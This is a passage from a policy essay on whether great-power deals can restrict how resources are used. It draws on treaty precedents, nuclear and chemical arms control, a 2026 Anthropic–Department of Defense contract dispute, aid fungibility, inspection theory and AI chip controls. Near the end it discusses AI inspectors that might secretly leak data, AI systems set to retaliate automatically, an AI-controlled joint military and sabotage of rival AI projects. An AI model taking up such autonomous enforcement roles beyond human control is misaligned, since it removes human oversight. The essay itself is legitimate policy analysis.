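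The ban on warlike use of Svalbard failed during the Second World War. Allied troops landed in 1941 and wrecked the mines, the Germans set up weather stations, and in 1943 two German battleships shelled the main settlements. Norway's promise did not bind invaders, and Norway had also agreed not to build fortifications that might have kept them out.

A newer dispute is over resources the negotiators did not foresee. The treaty covers the islands and their territorial waters, but the law of the sea later gave coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles out. Norway maintains that other countries' equal rights end at the edge of the territorial waters, while the European Union has claimed a share of the snow crab beyond it. Norway's Supreme Court sided with the Norwegian government in 2023. The treaty settled both ownership and use, but it did not clearly cover a kind of property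 that appeared later, and an early deal would probably leave many more such gaps.

The Antarctic Treaty sets firm rules on use without deciding who owns the continent. Seven countries had claimed parts of it, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land. Under Article IV, no country has to give up its claim, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its own claim or weaken another's. A government therefore gains no legal title by building more bases than its rivals, which removes much of the reason to race. When Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, the fighting stayed north of the treaty area.

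This was fairly easy to agree on because nobody had found anything in Antarctica worth the cost of extracting. When governments became more interested in minerals, they spent most of the 1980s negotiating a convention to regulate mining. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the treaty's members adopted a protocol that bans mining (Article 7). As long as nobody may mine or build military bases, owning the land is worth little. The frozen claims could become a serious problem if members ever lifted the ban, which will become somewhat easier from 2048.

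### How the superpowers came to limit themselves in space

The Outer Space Treaty is the most relevant of the three to early deals, because it already covers the asteroids and planets that such deals might divide. According to Gallagher and Steinbruner's *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, the United States wanted a legal right to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries without their permission, and the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid having Soviet nuclear weapons permanently overhead. In return, the Americans accepted several obligations to other countries, including a clause, proposed by Brazil, that the use of space should benefit all countries, however poor. The limits on weapons were thus part of a bargain that also gave each side a freedom it valued.

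Lawyers had argued for a decade about whether it was too early to make rules. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, quotes the US Navy's chief lawyer, Chester Ward, who thought writing space law in 1957 would be as futile as drafting a highway code without knowing how cars perform. Others pointed to governments' failure to put the atomic bomb under international control in the 1940s and warned that rivalry would soon make agreement impossible. Moorhouse's critics and supporters could have much the same argument about early deals.

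The Outer Space Treaty mostly lists what countries must not do in space and leaves open what they should do there. In this it resembles an early deal with a few prohibitions and no positive plans. The treaty has lasted, but its list of prohibitions is short. Gallagher and Steinbruner note that it has no rule against conventional weapons in orbit, nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, or most anti-satellite weapons. Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union successfully tested a system designed to send a nuclear warhead partway around the Earth in orbit and then bring it down. The treaty bans stationing nuclear weapons in space, but it arguably did not cover this system because the warhead would never complete an orbit.

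Article II of the Outer Space Treaty stops a country from claiming the Moon but does not specify who owns ore dug out of it. The Moon Treaty of 1979 would have left that to an international authority, which states were to set up just before mining became feasible. On Moorhouse's reasoning, this is almost the worst possible time, because by then everyone can see who will do the mining. Both superpowers insisted on their right to exploit what they found, and neither joined. Since 2015, American law has recognised companies' ownership of whatever they extract in space, so the ban on claiming territory has not prevented a race for the resources in it.

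### Reactors supplied for peaceful purposes

Civilian nuclear technology is the closest precedent for handing over a powerful resource on condition of peaceful use. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries with nuclear technology share its benefits, an idea that became known as Atoms for Peace. The United States then provided research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, was supposed to promote nuclear energy and, under Article II of its statute, to ensure that its help did not serve any military purpose.

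In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water needed to run it. India promised to use the reactor and everything it produced only for peaceful purposes and gave the United States a similar assurance about the heavy water, but neither supplier secured a right to inspect.

A reactor of this type produces plutonium as it runs. India built a plant to extract the plutonium, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. Indian officials called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that India had kept its promise.

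Their argument was less strange in 1974 than it seems now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing natural gas. In 1971, Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had warned Indira Gandhi that using Canadian-supplied material in any explosive device would force Canada to reconsider its help. She replied that there was no need to discuss a hypothetical case. But the promise did not define "peaceful" or name anyone else to interpret it, so in practice India decided what it meant and, in Grossman and Hart's terms, had residual control over the use that mattered most.

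Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation within days and ended it permanently two years later. It could not take back the reactor, which India kept running until 2010, or the knowledge Indian scientists had gained from it. The United States had more leverage over the power station at Tarapur, which needed regular deliveries of American fuel. A 1978 law required buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, and when India refused, the United States stopped the deliveries. France then took over as supplier.

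The main exporting countries had begun meeting after the 1974 test to agree on common conditions, so that buyers could not shop around like this. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 they too made inspection of all nuclear sites a condition of major sales. But in 2008, after the United States decided it wanted India as a strategic partner, the group exempted India from this rule. By then India had tested more weapons and become much richer. Conditions that suppliers impose on a weak owner may therefore not last if the owner grows stronger.

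### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India never joined, avoided the ambiguity that India exploited. Article II bars countries without nuclear weapons from building any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of records and inspections, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and Article IV protects their right to nuclear energy.

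The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a use restriction in almost exactly Moorhouse's sense. It lets each country keep its uranium and reactors but forbids one use of them. But the treaty also allows a country to acquire nearly everything it needs for a bomb, as long as inspectors can account for the material. By June 2025, Iran was still a member and had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and has little civilian use. Article X also lets a country leave with three months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are in danger. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Both features favour whichever country can rearm fastest, and a ban on weapons in an early deal would have the same weakness.

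Nuclear weapons have still spread far less since the treaty than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The usual count today is nine. It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed, because many of the countries that could have built a bomb were also under American protection and would have risked losing that protection by building one.

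### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

India is a single case, so political scientists have looked for a wider pattern. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. The link held even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists.

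In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own assistance to countries, which covers everything from cancer treatment to uranium processing. They found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, meaning the production and handling of reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. If they are right, the IAEA has made military use more likely even though it is responsible for preventing it.

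Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes from 1954 to 2000 and found no statistically significant difference in how often they began to pursue weapons. Most of the countries that sought a bomb did so before they had an energy programme. Only five started afterwards or under cover of one: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only India and Pakistan had built a bomb by 2000. Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier, but argues that it also attracts scrutiny and makes a country depend on foreign suppliers, who can cut it off.

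Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of them with countries that never built a power station, while Miller counted energy programmes. A research reactor like CIRUS can produce plutonium, which makes building a weapon more tempting, without making its owner depend on foreign fuel as a power programme often does.

Help can also raise the risk of a weapons programme a lot even if most recipients remain peaceful. Suppose a country without help has a 0.2% chance each year of starting a programme, and help doubles that to 0.4%. Over 40 years, the chance would be about 8% without help and 15% with it. Fuhrmann would be right that help is dangerous, even though 85% of recipients would not start a programme in that time. Because so few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, a study could easily miss such a doubling, so Miller's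 failure to find a significant difference does not rule one out.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in all of these studies. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, and in that case the ambition leads to the agreement. Fuhrmann controlled for military threats and other motives, but a researcher cannot fully measure an intention that a government is hiding. Early deals would have the same problem, because the country most eager for "peaceful" launch systems might be the one planning to use them as weapons.

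Miller's explanation is more useful for early deals than his average is. Conditions on use work best when the owner still needs something from whoever imposed them. Two countries that each received half of the solar system might soon need nothing from each other.

### A ban on purposes

Chemicals are even harder to restrict than reactors because many of those used in weapons also have industrial uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Thiodiglycol is used to make both mustard gas and some pen inks. A treaty that banned every chemical with a military use would close much of the chemical industry, but chemists could get around a fixed list by inventing chemicals that were not on it.

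The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 instead bans a purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon, and so do the ingredients for making it, unless

- someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement, and
- its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

The same substance can therefore be legal or illegal depending on who uses it and why. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but Article I forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. The convention's three lists of chemicals mainly determine what countries must declare and what inspectors routinely check. A chemical can fall under the ban without being on a list.

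The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals not on its lists. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. This was already illegal, although members did not add Novichoks to the lists until the following year. Chlorine, which Syrian government forces dropped on towns during the civil war, is still not listed because the world needs it to clean drinking water.

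The requirement about types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure, since they cannot observe a purpose. Suppose a factory declares that it makes thiodiglycol for ink and that its customers need 20 tonnes a year. If it produces 500 tonnes, the inspectors can ask where the other 480 went, and sales records might show that they went to a dye manufacturer abroad. Inspectors therefore need to know how much is normal for the industry, and they need access to accounts and customers as well as to tanks and pipes. Companies worry that this will expose their trade secrets, so the convention has detailed rules on confidentiality and the limits of inspections.

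India's promise to Canada was also about purpose, but without an agreed measure or an outside judge. A restriction in an early deal could follow the convention, for example by forbidding a country to build far more launch capacity than its declared projects need. The method has two weaknesses that would matter more in space than in a chemical factory:

- It depends on weapons requiring more than the peaceful use does. If one ordinary cargo ship could destroy a city, there would be no suspicious surplus to find.
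- It works badly when the peaceful need is enormous or unknown. A government that planned to move a million people to another star could justify almost any number of engines.

A general ban also leaves more room for argument than a list does. Members of the convention have disagreed for years over whether police may use drugs that knock people unconscious. In 2002 Russian forces pumped such a drug into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and it killed more than 100 hostages. The clearest bans for an early deal would combine a general rule to cover new inventions with a list of the worst known cases that nobody could dispute.

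### Have great powers ever given up a powerful weapon?

Sceptics often claim that major powers have never given up a powerful military technology unless they had a substitute. *A Security Regime for Outer Space* (West and Doucet, 2022) recounts that the strategist Colin Gray went further and considered arms control "either impossible or unimportant". On this view, states agree to ban only what they do not need, so trying to ban decisive weapons in an early deal would be hopeless.

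The most famous examples broadly fit the claim about substitutes.

| What major powers gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|
| Some of their battleships (1922) | The rest of their battleships, with cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Nuclear weapons |
| Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (1987) | Missiles on submarines and aircraft, and longer-range missiles on land |
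| Chemical weapons (1993) | Nuclear weapons and accurate conventional bombs |

These agreements did not always hold. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the ban, and the United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Only lesser powers have given up nuclear weapons completely. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, when the threats on its borders were fading. Ukraine had never been able to launch the Soviet warheads on its territory independently, and it handed them over in return for assurances that Russia later violated by invading.

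Restraint over anti-satellite weapons is a partial exception. According to Gallagher and Steinbruner, neither superpower made a sustained effort during the Cold War to build a large anti-satellite system, although both had the technology. The United States learned that nuclear explosions in space would damage its own satellites too. Under President Nixon it kept a rudimentary system but cut research on better ones, because these would not deter a Soviet attack and might provoke the Soviets into improving theirs. Neither side had another way to blind its enemy's satellites as effectively. Both held back because they depended on satellites, but the restraint was informal. It weakened when relations deteriorated in the mid-1970s, and the Reagan administration abandoned it.

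The sceptics' claim is close to the truth, but it is very hard to refute because a great power always has some other weapon that one could call a substitute. A nuclear bomb, for example, is a poor replacement for an untraceable biological weapon. The claim would be more informative if the sceptics specified in advance what counted as a substitute.

It also concerns weapons that states already have. Officers have built careers on these weapons, factories depend on them, and the country that would lose most from a ban knows that it would. None of this is true yet of weapons that could destroy settlements around another star. A closer comparison is the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which both superpowers accepted before either had put one there. No country is known to have broken the ban in almost 60 years, but it may now face its hardest test. In 2024, American officials said that Russia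 was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied this and vetoed a United Nations resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

The sceptics' examples do suggest that states accept bans more easily when they can still protect themselves in other ways. This is another reason to let each party to an early deal keep limited forces.

### Why signed treaties are a biased sample

West and Doucet examined 56 arms control agreements for lessons that might apply to space. They conclude that agreements can manage technology with both civilian and military uses, that countries do not have to trust each other before they start, and that verification is only one of several necessary tools. But they examined only agreements that states reached, so a feature that most of the 56 share might help agreements succeed, or it might be equally common among proposals that failed. West and Doucet partly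 allow for this by discussing areas where states have resisted limits, such as naval forces, and they acknowledge that 40 years of United Nations talks on weapons in space have largely failed.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that although states mostly comply with the treaties they sign, this may be because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. High compliance would then be almost no evidence that states would obey a treaty that required a real sacrifice.

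The record of past agreements could be misleading. Suppose diplomats propose 100 bans, 80 on weapons of little value and 20 on decisive ones.

| | Minor weapons | Decisive weapons | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans proposed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Bans signed | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Signed bans that states obey | 54 | 1 | 55 |

States obeyed 89% of the treaties that were signed, but a proposal to ban a decisive weapon had only a 5% chance of becoming a treaty that states obeyed.

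*The Province of All Mankind* recounts that many scholars believe the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty only because weapons in space were impractical at the time and missiles on Earth remained a cheaper way to deliver nuclear warheads. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space.

If those scholars are right, the treaty is weak evidence that states will give up weapons they badly want. But it is better evidence for early deals than for arms control in general, because early deals would also involve weapons that nobody can build yet. States may be willing to sign at that stage because they give up little by doing so. But so far, the treaty's history provides only a little evidence about whether they will still obey when the weapons become useful. The Antarctic example has the same limitation, since nobody has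 yet had much to gain from breaking the rules there.

The bias can also make treaties look less effective than they are. Governments do not negotiate bans on weapons that nobody would build anyway, and they often put the most effort into banning the most dangerous ones. A treaty may therefore have a poor record because it deals with a hard problem. Nuclear weapons spread to several countries after 1968, but more countries might have built them without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

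### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Studying failed negotiations would help correct a sample that includes only successful ones, but most failures leave little public evidence. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, left a detailed court record. It concerned a private contract rather than a treaty, and the resource was an AI model, Claude.

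American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI would make possible.

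Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Department. He gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could expose the government to sabotage or spying.

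The two sides were arguing about residual control. Under the Department's clause, the law would be the only limit, and the government would decide every use the law left open. Anthropic wanted the contract to settle two of those uses in advance. The Department had a serious argument that an elected government, not a company, should make military decisions. Amodei agreed in principle but did not think this obliged Anthropic to supply its product for every purpose.

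The courts have so far ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and it set aside one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinions. The majority held that a supplier able to change how a product works can be a risk even if its intentions are noble. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deception and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

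On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's online case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely. The Department did not wait for the outcome. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Department had nearly finished preparing to replace Claude in its classified work.

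Anthropic was in a weaker position than Canada had been with India. Both suppliers relied on a promise and could not directly see how the buyer used the product. But the nuclear exporters could respond to India's test by agreeing on common conditions, whereas Anthropic acted alone and the Department could turn to its competitors. The government also had legal power over the company, and before the deadline Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. A private company is therefore poorly placed to enforce limits on what its own government does. In a deal between the United States and China, at least neither country could replace or command the other.

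The appeals court's reasoning points to a further difficulty in enforcing such limits, which is that a supplier's continuing influence over its product looks to the buyer like a security threat. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority replied that the Department would need new versions of the model, and that Anthropic could shape their behaviour through training. Continuing influence of this kind gave the United States leverage over India's power station at Tarapur, and it could help an AI supplier enforce a ban on certain uses. A great power would probably object to such influence even more strongly if the supplier were its rival.

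## Detecting and deterring forbidden uses

Once two governments have recorded who owns an asteroid, the record stays valid until someone sells it. But if they also ban building weapons there, someone has to keep watching for as long as the ban lasts. If an owner has a 1% chance each year of breaking the ban unnoticed, the chance of this happening at least once in a century is 63%.

Theft is also easier to notice than misuse. If China seized an American asteroid, the Americans would know. If the Americans built missiles inside their own asteroid, they would control the site, the staff and the records, and China might not find out until the missiles arrived. If an owner tortured digital minds, perhaps nobody outside would ever find out.

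### What it takes to deter a breach

An owner who cares only about their own interests will obey a limit if

gain from a breach ≤ chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a company could gain 50 units from a forbidden use, and a court could fine it 200. The fine is enough to deter this if the chance of detection is at least 25%. If inspectors catch only one breach in ten, the fine has to be 500.

Detection deters violations only if punishment follows. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement and the negotiations around it. If inspectors detect 80% of breaches and governments punish half of those, a violator faces a 40% chance of punishment.

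A court can make up for poor detection with a larger fine, but this works badly between great powers, because a country that secretly built a decisive weapon could defeat whoever was supposed to punish it. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* points out that sanctions and a damaged reputation mean little to a country that can take everything by breaking its word. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance of detecting a breach while there is still time to stop it.

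Suppose two countries have 5,000 units each, and one of them can secretly build a weapon that would win it all 10,000. The table shows how likely the other country must be to catch it in time.

| What a cheat loses if caught in time | Chance needed if it values every unit equally | Chance needed with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 83% | 76% |
| 2,500 units | 67% | 50% |
| All but 1 unit | 50% | 8% |

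The penalty in the bottom row is the harshest possible, because a country cannot lose more than it has. Even under that penalty, a government that values every unit equally would be willing to cheat whenever it had a better than even chance of finishing the weapon unnoticed. A cautious government is much easier to deter, but only if it believes its rival would impose the penalty.

Cruelty to digital minds is different because it does not disarm the people who could punish the owner, so a penalty can still work even if they discover it decades later. The difficulty is finding someone willing to make sacrifices to punish the owner on behalf of strangers.

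### Moving old resources to a forbidden use

A limit that covers only the resources from a deal can fail even if the owner fully complies. Suppose a country has 10 units of resources and spends 4 on weapons and 6 on civilian projects. A deal gives it 5 more, on condition that it spends none of them on weapons. The country wants to keep spending 40% of its resources on weapons, which is now 6 units. So it spends the 5 new units on civilian projects and moves 2 of its old units from civilian projects to weapons. It now spends 6 units on weapons and 9 on civilian projects, as it would have without the condition.

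The condition has an effect only when the country wants to spend more on weapons than it has in unrestricted resources.

| Old resources | New resources, not for weapons | What it wants to spend on weapons (40%) | What it can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 4,990 | 2,000 | 10 |

Early deals would probably look like the bottom row, since the new resources would dwarf what countries own today. A ban on using the new resources for weapons would then prevent nearly all the military spending. But the 10 unrestricted units of old resources might be enough for a decisive weapon, and if the country reinvested them and doubled them every year, it would have more than 5,000 after nine years. Unrestricted resources would also grow this way if the ban covered a new asteroid but not the factories its owner built from the metal.

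*What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* (Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop, 1998) explains that if a donor pays for a project the government would have carried out anyway, the aid really pays for something else. Economists call such aid fungible, and donors have worried about this problem for decades.

The best-known test is *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998), which compared government budgets in 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990 with the cheap loans each country received for particular sectors. An extra dollar of loans for agriculture brought no measurable increase in government spending on agriculture. An extra dollar for energy raised energy spending by about 36 cents. An extra dollar for transport and communication raised spending there by 92 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full dollar.

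They are unsure why transport was different. Donors often required the government to pay a share of transport projects, which left it less room to cut its own spending. A government also can't easily build slightly less of a road or port.

The study found no sign that governments diverted the loans to their armed forces. This is only mildly reassuring, because the estimates for defence are too imprecise to rule out quite large diversions.

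Later work suggests that diversion may be less common than these results imply. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, a study of education and health, separates aid that passes through the government's budget from aid that does not. Suppose a donor pays foreign teachers $10 million directly, while the government keeps spending $50 million on its own schools. A researcher who expects the education budget to rise to $60 million will wrongly conclude that the government diverted all the aid. Technical help of this kind makes up most aid to education and health, and the study finds that it hardly displaces governments' own spending. Devarajan and colleagues found that aid to Africa was partly fungible.

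The evidence shows that substitution is common but not inevitable. It is least likely when the new resources pay for something the recipient would not otherwise have bought. This suggests that a great power that already wants weapons will find substitution easy, because it will have plenty of civilian spending that the new resources can replace.

A limit has to cover everything a party owns if the resources it holds outside the deal would be enough for a dangerous amount of the forbidden use. This applies to decisive weapons that take few resources to build, and to cruelty, because the victims suffer just as much whichever resources the owner uses. A narrower limit is enough for a weapon that would take the output of a whole star, if the party has no other star. Feyzioglu and colleagues similarly think donors should tie aid to a government's whole spending programme instead of a single project.

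### Inspection can make a country easier to attack

Covering everything a country owns means inspecting a lot of it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. If one leaves out the cost of arming and the discounting of later rounds, the watched state obeys when

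[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G.

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watching state notices work that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. S is the two states' total gain from the deal, which is therefore the most the watching state could offer as a reward for obeying and later withdraw.

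With invented values of 20 for S and 100 for G, the watching state needs a 21% chance of noticing forbidden work if each round of that work has a 5% chance of success. The required chance of noticing rises to 44% if the chance of success is 10%, and to 71% if it is 15%. AI that made weapons research faster would therefore require much closer inspection.

Coe and Vaynman then prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough inspections, the watching state would learn of a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. It might still lose, but the deal would not have made its position worse. Early deals are less safe in this respect because they may give a cheating state resources it would not otherwise have had.

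Inspectors who check a base for forbidden missiles also learn where its guards are and how to attack it. Suppose inspectors must see 60% of a country's sites to deter cheating, but an enemy that has seen more than 40% could launch a successful surprise attack. No level of inspection would then both deter cheating and keep the country safe. If the country moved its sensitive bases away from the factories that inspectors needed to see, it might be able to safely reveal up to 80% of its sites, and any level of inspection between 60% and 80% would work.

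Iraq, one of their examples, had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had hidden so much in the past that American intelligence agencies were not reassured when they found no direct evidence of weapons. The United States invaded in 2003.

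Between the world wars, France wanted inspections that would show whether Germany was rearming, while Britain feared that they would expose its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem arose in some of the most important cases, although fear of inspection didn't necessarily cause all of that spending.

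The argument helps show which limits on use are practical. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and slow, so inspectors can check them without touring every military base. Turning that material into bombs takes less space and could happen at many bases. Coe and Vaynman add that if a country may keep 100 nuclear weapons rather than none, inspectors can be less thorough, because one hidden bomb matters less. This is another advantage of letting each party to an early deal keep limited forces.

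Inspection is harder when the same equipment has peaceful uses, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) discuss in *Dual Use Deception*. A ban on all large engines would be easy to check but would end space travel, while allowing engines only for cargo would require inspecting the cargo.

AI inspectors might reduce the conflict between inspection and security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI could examine code and commands inside a facility and report only whether the facility was obeying the rules. A human inspector would remember other things they had seen there. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a similar idea called structured transparency.

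Both sides would have to trust the inspector, though. The inspected country would worry that the inspector was secretly sending out more than a verdict, and its rival would worry that the country was feeding the inspector false data. The inspector also could not report on a factory that nobody had shown it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call the idea speculative.

### Four ways to enforce a limit between great powers

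Moorhouse suggests several mechanisms for keeping great powers to a deal. He designed them for dividing resources, and some would enforce limits on use much better than others.

**Balanced growth.** If two countries grow in step, each can retaliate when the other grows too fast, but this deters only a country that cares enough about the future. Suppose a country gains 50 units once by cheating, then loses 10 units every year to retaliation. If it discounts future losses at 10% a year, it values them at about 100 units and complies, but at 25% it values them at only 40 units and cheats.

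Balanced growth is better suited to limiting how much a country grows than how it uses its resources. Astronomers could estimate how much of a star's energy a country was collecting, because its collectors would dim the star and give off heat. But they could not tell from the dimming and heat whether the energy was going to hospitals or weapons laboratories. Retaliating in kind would also be useless against a country that mistreated digital minds, since mistreating more of them would help nobody.

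A ban could last about 20 years, the period Moorhouse suggests for a modest first deal. It would need less monitoring, and governments might accept it more easily. But it could set off the race he fears before it expires. If countries could convert their ordinary factories to weapons production in two years, the ban would start to fail by year 18, or earlier if each country expected the other to start then. It would be safer to keep the ban until both countries agreed to lift it, with regular reviews of the details, although either could then demand concessions in return for its consent.

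A country could bind itself to a deal by handing some decisions to AI systems that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served the country's interests. It could also install systems that would damage its own facilities if it broke the deal. This addresses the fear that nobody will be left to punish a cheat, because punishment would no longer depend on the victim's survival or willingness to act.

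Moorhouse's main worry is that a rival would find it hard to verify what such a system does. Limits on use raise two more problems. A country could obey the AI in its declared factories and build a secret factory without it, which is another form of substitution. It is also often unclear whether a use is forbidden, as with India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion in 1974. If a system judged 1,000 innocent projects a year and wrongly condemned one in a thousand, each year would bring a 63% chance of at least one unjust punishment. Automatic penalties should therefore be small and reversible, or apply only to unmistakable breaches.

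Moorhouse proposes a jointly built military controlled by AI. Unlike a rival government, it could protect victims who had no country to defend them, and it could inspect everything both parties owned without revealing either one's secrets to the other. It is the best mechanism for enforcing limits on use, but also the most dangerous. Moorhouse also suggests a milder version, in which the countries merge some functions and come to depend on each other, as members of the European Union did with trade and currency.

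He is fairly unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not". Combining the mechanisms seems more promising than relying on any one of them, because they can support each other. For example, balanced growth could give an inspector time to find a breach before it becomes decisive.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If punishment would come too late, a country could instead try to stop the breach from succeeding. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues think already exists between AI powers.

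Rivals could respond to a bid for dominance in escalating steps. They would begin by spying and then secretly sabotage the training of the AI. If that failed, they could openly attack data centres or power plants, first with computer viruses and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Data centres are hard to protect, because building them underground could take three to five times as long and would still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff.

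The threat of sabotage could also help enforce limits on use. A country that wanted to protect its ordinary AI services from sabotage would have a reason to let inspectors confirm that they were ordinary. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals could also agree on joint off-switches.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons to doubt that the standoff would last. Each country would have to be able to see and damage its rivals' projects, which may be easy only while advanced AI needs many thousands of chips in one place. The projects' security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in rival governments.

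Distance would make sabotage even less reliable. If a country built a weapon near a star four light years away, its rival on Earth would see four-year-old images and need more than four years to send anything there. Sabotage also conflicts with a ban on weapons, because every country would have to keep the means to attack the others. It would be a bad remedy for cruelty to digital minds too, since destroying the computers could kill the victims. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and it is more plausible as a way to gain time for inspections than as a permanent way to enforce limits.

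### Where AI chips are and what they do

American controls on AI chips are testing whether a supplier can limit how others use a powerful technology. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Front companies make smuggling easier. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese firm Huawei used them to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

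Until recently, Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced US AI chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. The rules restricted who could own the chips much more than who could use them. The US Commerce Department began to close this gap on 16 November 2026. Starting 90 days after that date, sellers will need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule also covers data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and adds licence requirements for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

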